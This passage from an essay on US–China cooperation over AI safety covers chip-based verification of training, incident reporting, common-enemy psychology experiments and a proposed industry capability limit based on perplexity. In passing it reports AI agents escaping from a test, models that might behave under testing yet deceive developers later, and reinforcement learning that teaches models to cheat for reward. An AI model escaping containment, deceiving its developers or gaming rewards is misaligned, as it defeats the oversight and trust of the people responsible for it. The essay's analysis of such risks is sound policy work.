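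The Chinese government's first AI Safety Governance Framework warned in 2024 that AI might one day gather resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Thorbecke nevertheless credits version 3.0, published in September 2026, with adding loss of control. Since 2024, officials have also announced plans for a law covering every stage of an AI system's life. A safety laboratory in Shanghai tested five leading open-weight models and found early forms of the abilities that could lead to a loss of control.

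Rivalry with the United States does not explain most of this. Thorbecke thinks the party has its own reason to prevent autonomous machines from getting out of control, because they could threaten its grip on power. The state security minister's essay supports her view. This motive is useful because it doesn't depend on relations with Washington, but it may lead the party to concentrate on the wrong faults, such as a chatbot criticising the party, which threatens only the regime.

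Thorbecke suggests that China and the United States might as well compete over who can control AI first, and Amodei has long wanted a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. This can work where customers can see which models are safer. A published report on Chinese models' weak safeguards gives Chinese companies a reason to strengthen them, especially if they want foreign customers. Competition works less well against the risk that a model behaves during tests but might deceive its developer later, because no company can advertise that it has solved a problem nobody can measure. Its competitors can also copy the look of an 81-page report without doing the work behind it.

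### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for research that the two countries could do together without much risk of advancing dangerous abilities, exposing sensitive information or giving the other side a chance to do harm. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols were among the more suitable subjects. Alignment research is harder to share because it can also make models more capable. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as safety research and then helped turn language models into ChatGPT.

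Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. Yonadav Shavit describes one design in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each AI chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, in a form that an inspector could later match without seeing the model. The chip's owner would then have to explain the record with a history of the training. Re-running small parts of that history would show whether it was genuine.

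Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 percent of a country's registered chips were training a forbidden model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^300). However, the sample would cover only registered chips. A government could hide chips from the inspectors or tamper with the software that keeps the records, and better training methods could let it build the same model with fewer chips. Inspections also reveal where the data centres are, which could help an enemy plan an attack. Even a perfect inspection system would show only how much computing went into a model, not whether the model was safe.

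Incident reports need less trust. After a case like the Hugging Face break-in, a government could tell its rival that AI agents had escaped from a test, what they were attacking and how to recognise them, without explaining how they were trained. But the warning would reveal something about the agents' abilities, and if it described an unrepaired software flaw, the other government could exploit that flaw. Each side might also keep quiet about its own failures and publicise the other's.

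The new channel's usefulness depends largely on which incidents it covers. Stan reports that before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. A channel limited to those incidents would help in an emergency, but it would leave out the small failures and near misses from which airlines learned most.

### Uncontrolled AI as a shared enemy

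The usual evidence that enemies will unite against a common problem comes from a summer camp. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys aged about eleven to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma and divided them into two groups. A tournament turned the groups against each other, and the boys burned flags and raided cabins. Shared meals led to food fights. The staff then arranged problems that affected everyone. They cut off the water supply and blamed vandals, and pretended that a truck bringing food would not start. After several such problems the hostility faded, and most of the boys chose to travel home on the same bus.

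The study is weaker than its fame suggests. It had only two groups, made up of very similar boys, and the staff did much to create the conflict. Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) describes an earlier camp, in 1953, where the boys stayed friends despite the staff's efforts to divide them, and Sherif abandoned the experiment. The psychologist Michael Billig argued that the adults were really a third group with power over the other two; nobody has such power over the United States and China.

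Sherif was also wary of using a common enemy to unite groups. At a camp in 1949 he had united rival groups by having them play against an outside team, and he thought this approach could lead to a larger conflict. At Robbers Cave he relied mainly on shared tasks, which are more like building a verification system together than treating AI as a common enemy.

Later experiments used money and an impersonal threat. Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave students in groups of six €40 each and asked them to pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If a group collected €120, its members kept what they had left. Otherwise, they might lose it. When the chance of loss was 90 percent, students who each paid a fair share would keep €20, while those in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 on average. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target. One group in ten reached it when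 the chance was 50 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) then varied what the players knew. Cooperation changed little when players were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but it collapsed when they did not know exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid it. This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how powerful a model can become before people lose control of it. Researchers also disagree about how likely such a loss of control is. Students playing for €40 are a poor substitute for governments, which can negotiate, inspect and punish, but which also have a much stronger temptation to cheat.

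AI differs from the threats in these experiments because each country is building the supposed enemy itself and hopes to use it against the other. Terrorists seeking nuclear material were outside both governments. Thorbecke observes that many Americans see Beijing itself as the safety risk. So far the two governments have treated uncontrolled AI as a shared worry, agreeing to talk about it and to keep people involved in major military operations, but neither has accepted a limit that would slow its own companies.

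### Limits on ability

Companies have gone further in proposing limits, at least on paper. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

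OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. The model processes a passage one word or part of a word at a time and gives each possible next piece a probability. If the pieces that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For three pieces with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, which means the predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely pieces.

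Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that tends to fall as developers train larger models on more data. An outside evaluator could measure it on secret passages without learning how the model works.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory at the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which sometimes teaches them to cheat for the reward.

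Kaplan's objection is serious, though it applies to almost any single measure. A limit could combine several tests, but that would lead to more arguments about whether a laboratory had exceeded it. The exchange is still unusual for two competing companies, because they discussed how to measure a limit and assumed that one might be useful. Publishing the figures also gave OpenAI and any interested readers in China some idea of how far Anthropic had got.

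An agreement between American laboratories would reduce the pressure they put on each other, which may be most of the pressure they feel. It would not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Under Amodei's rule, American companies could stay at a limit only until their lead ran out, unless the Chinese companies accepted the same limit and someone could check that they kept to it.
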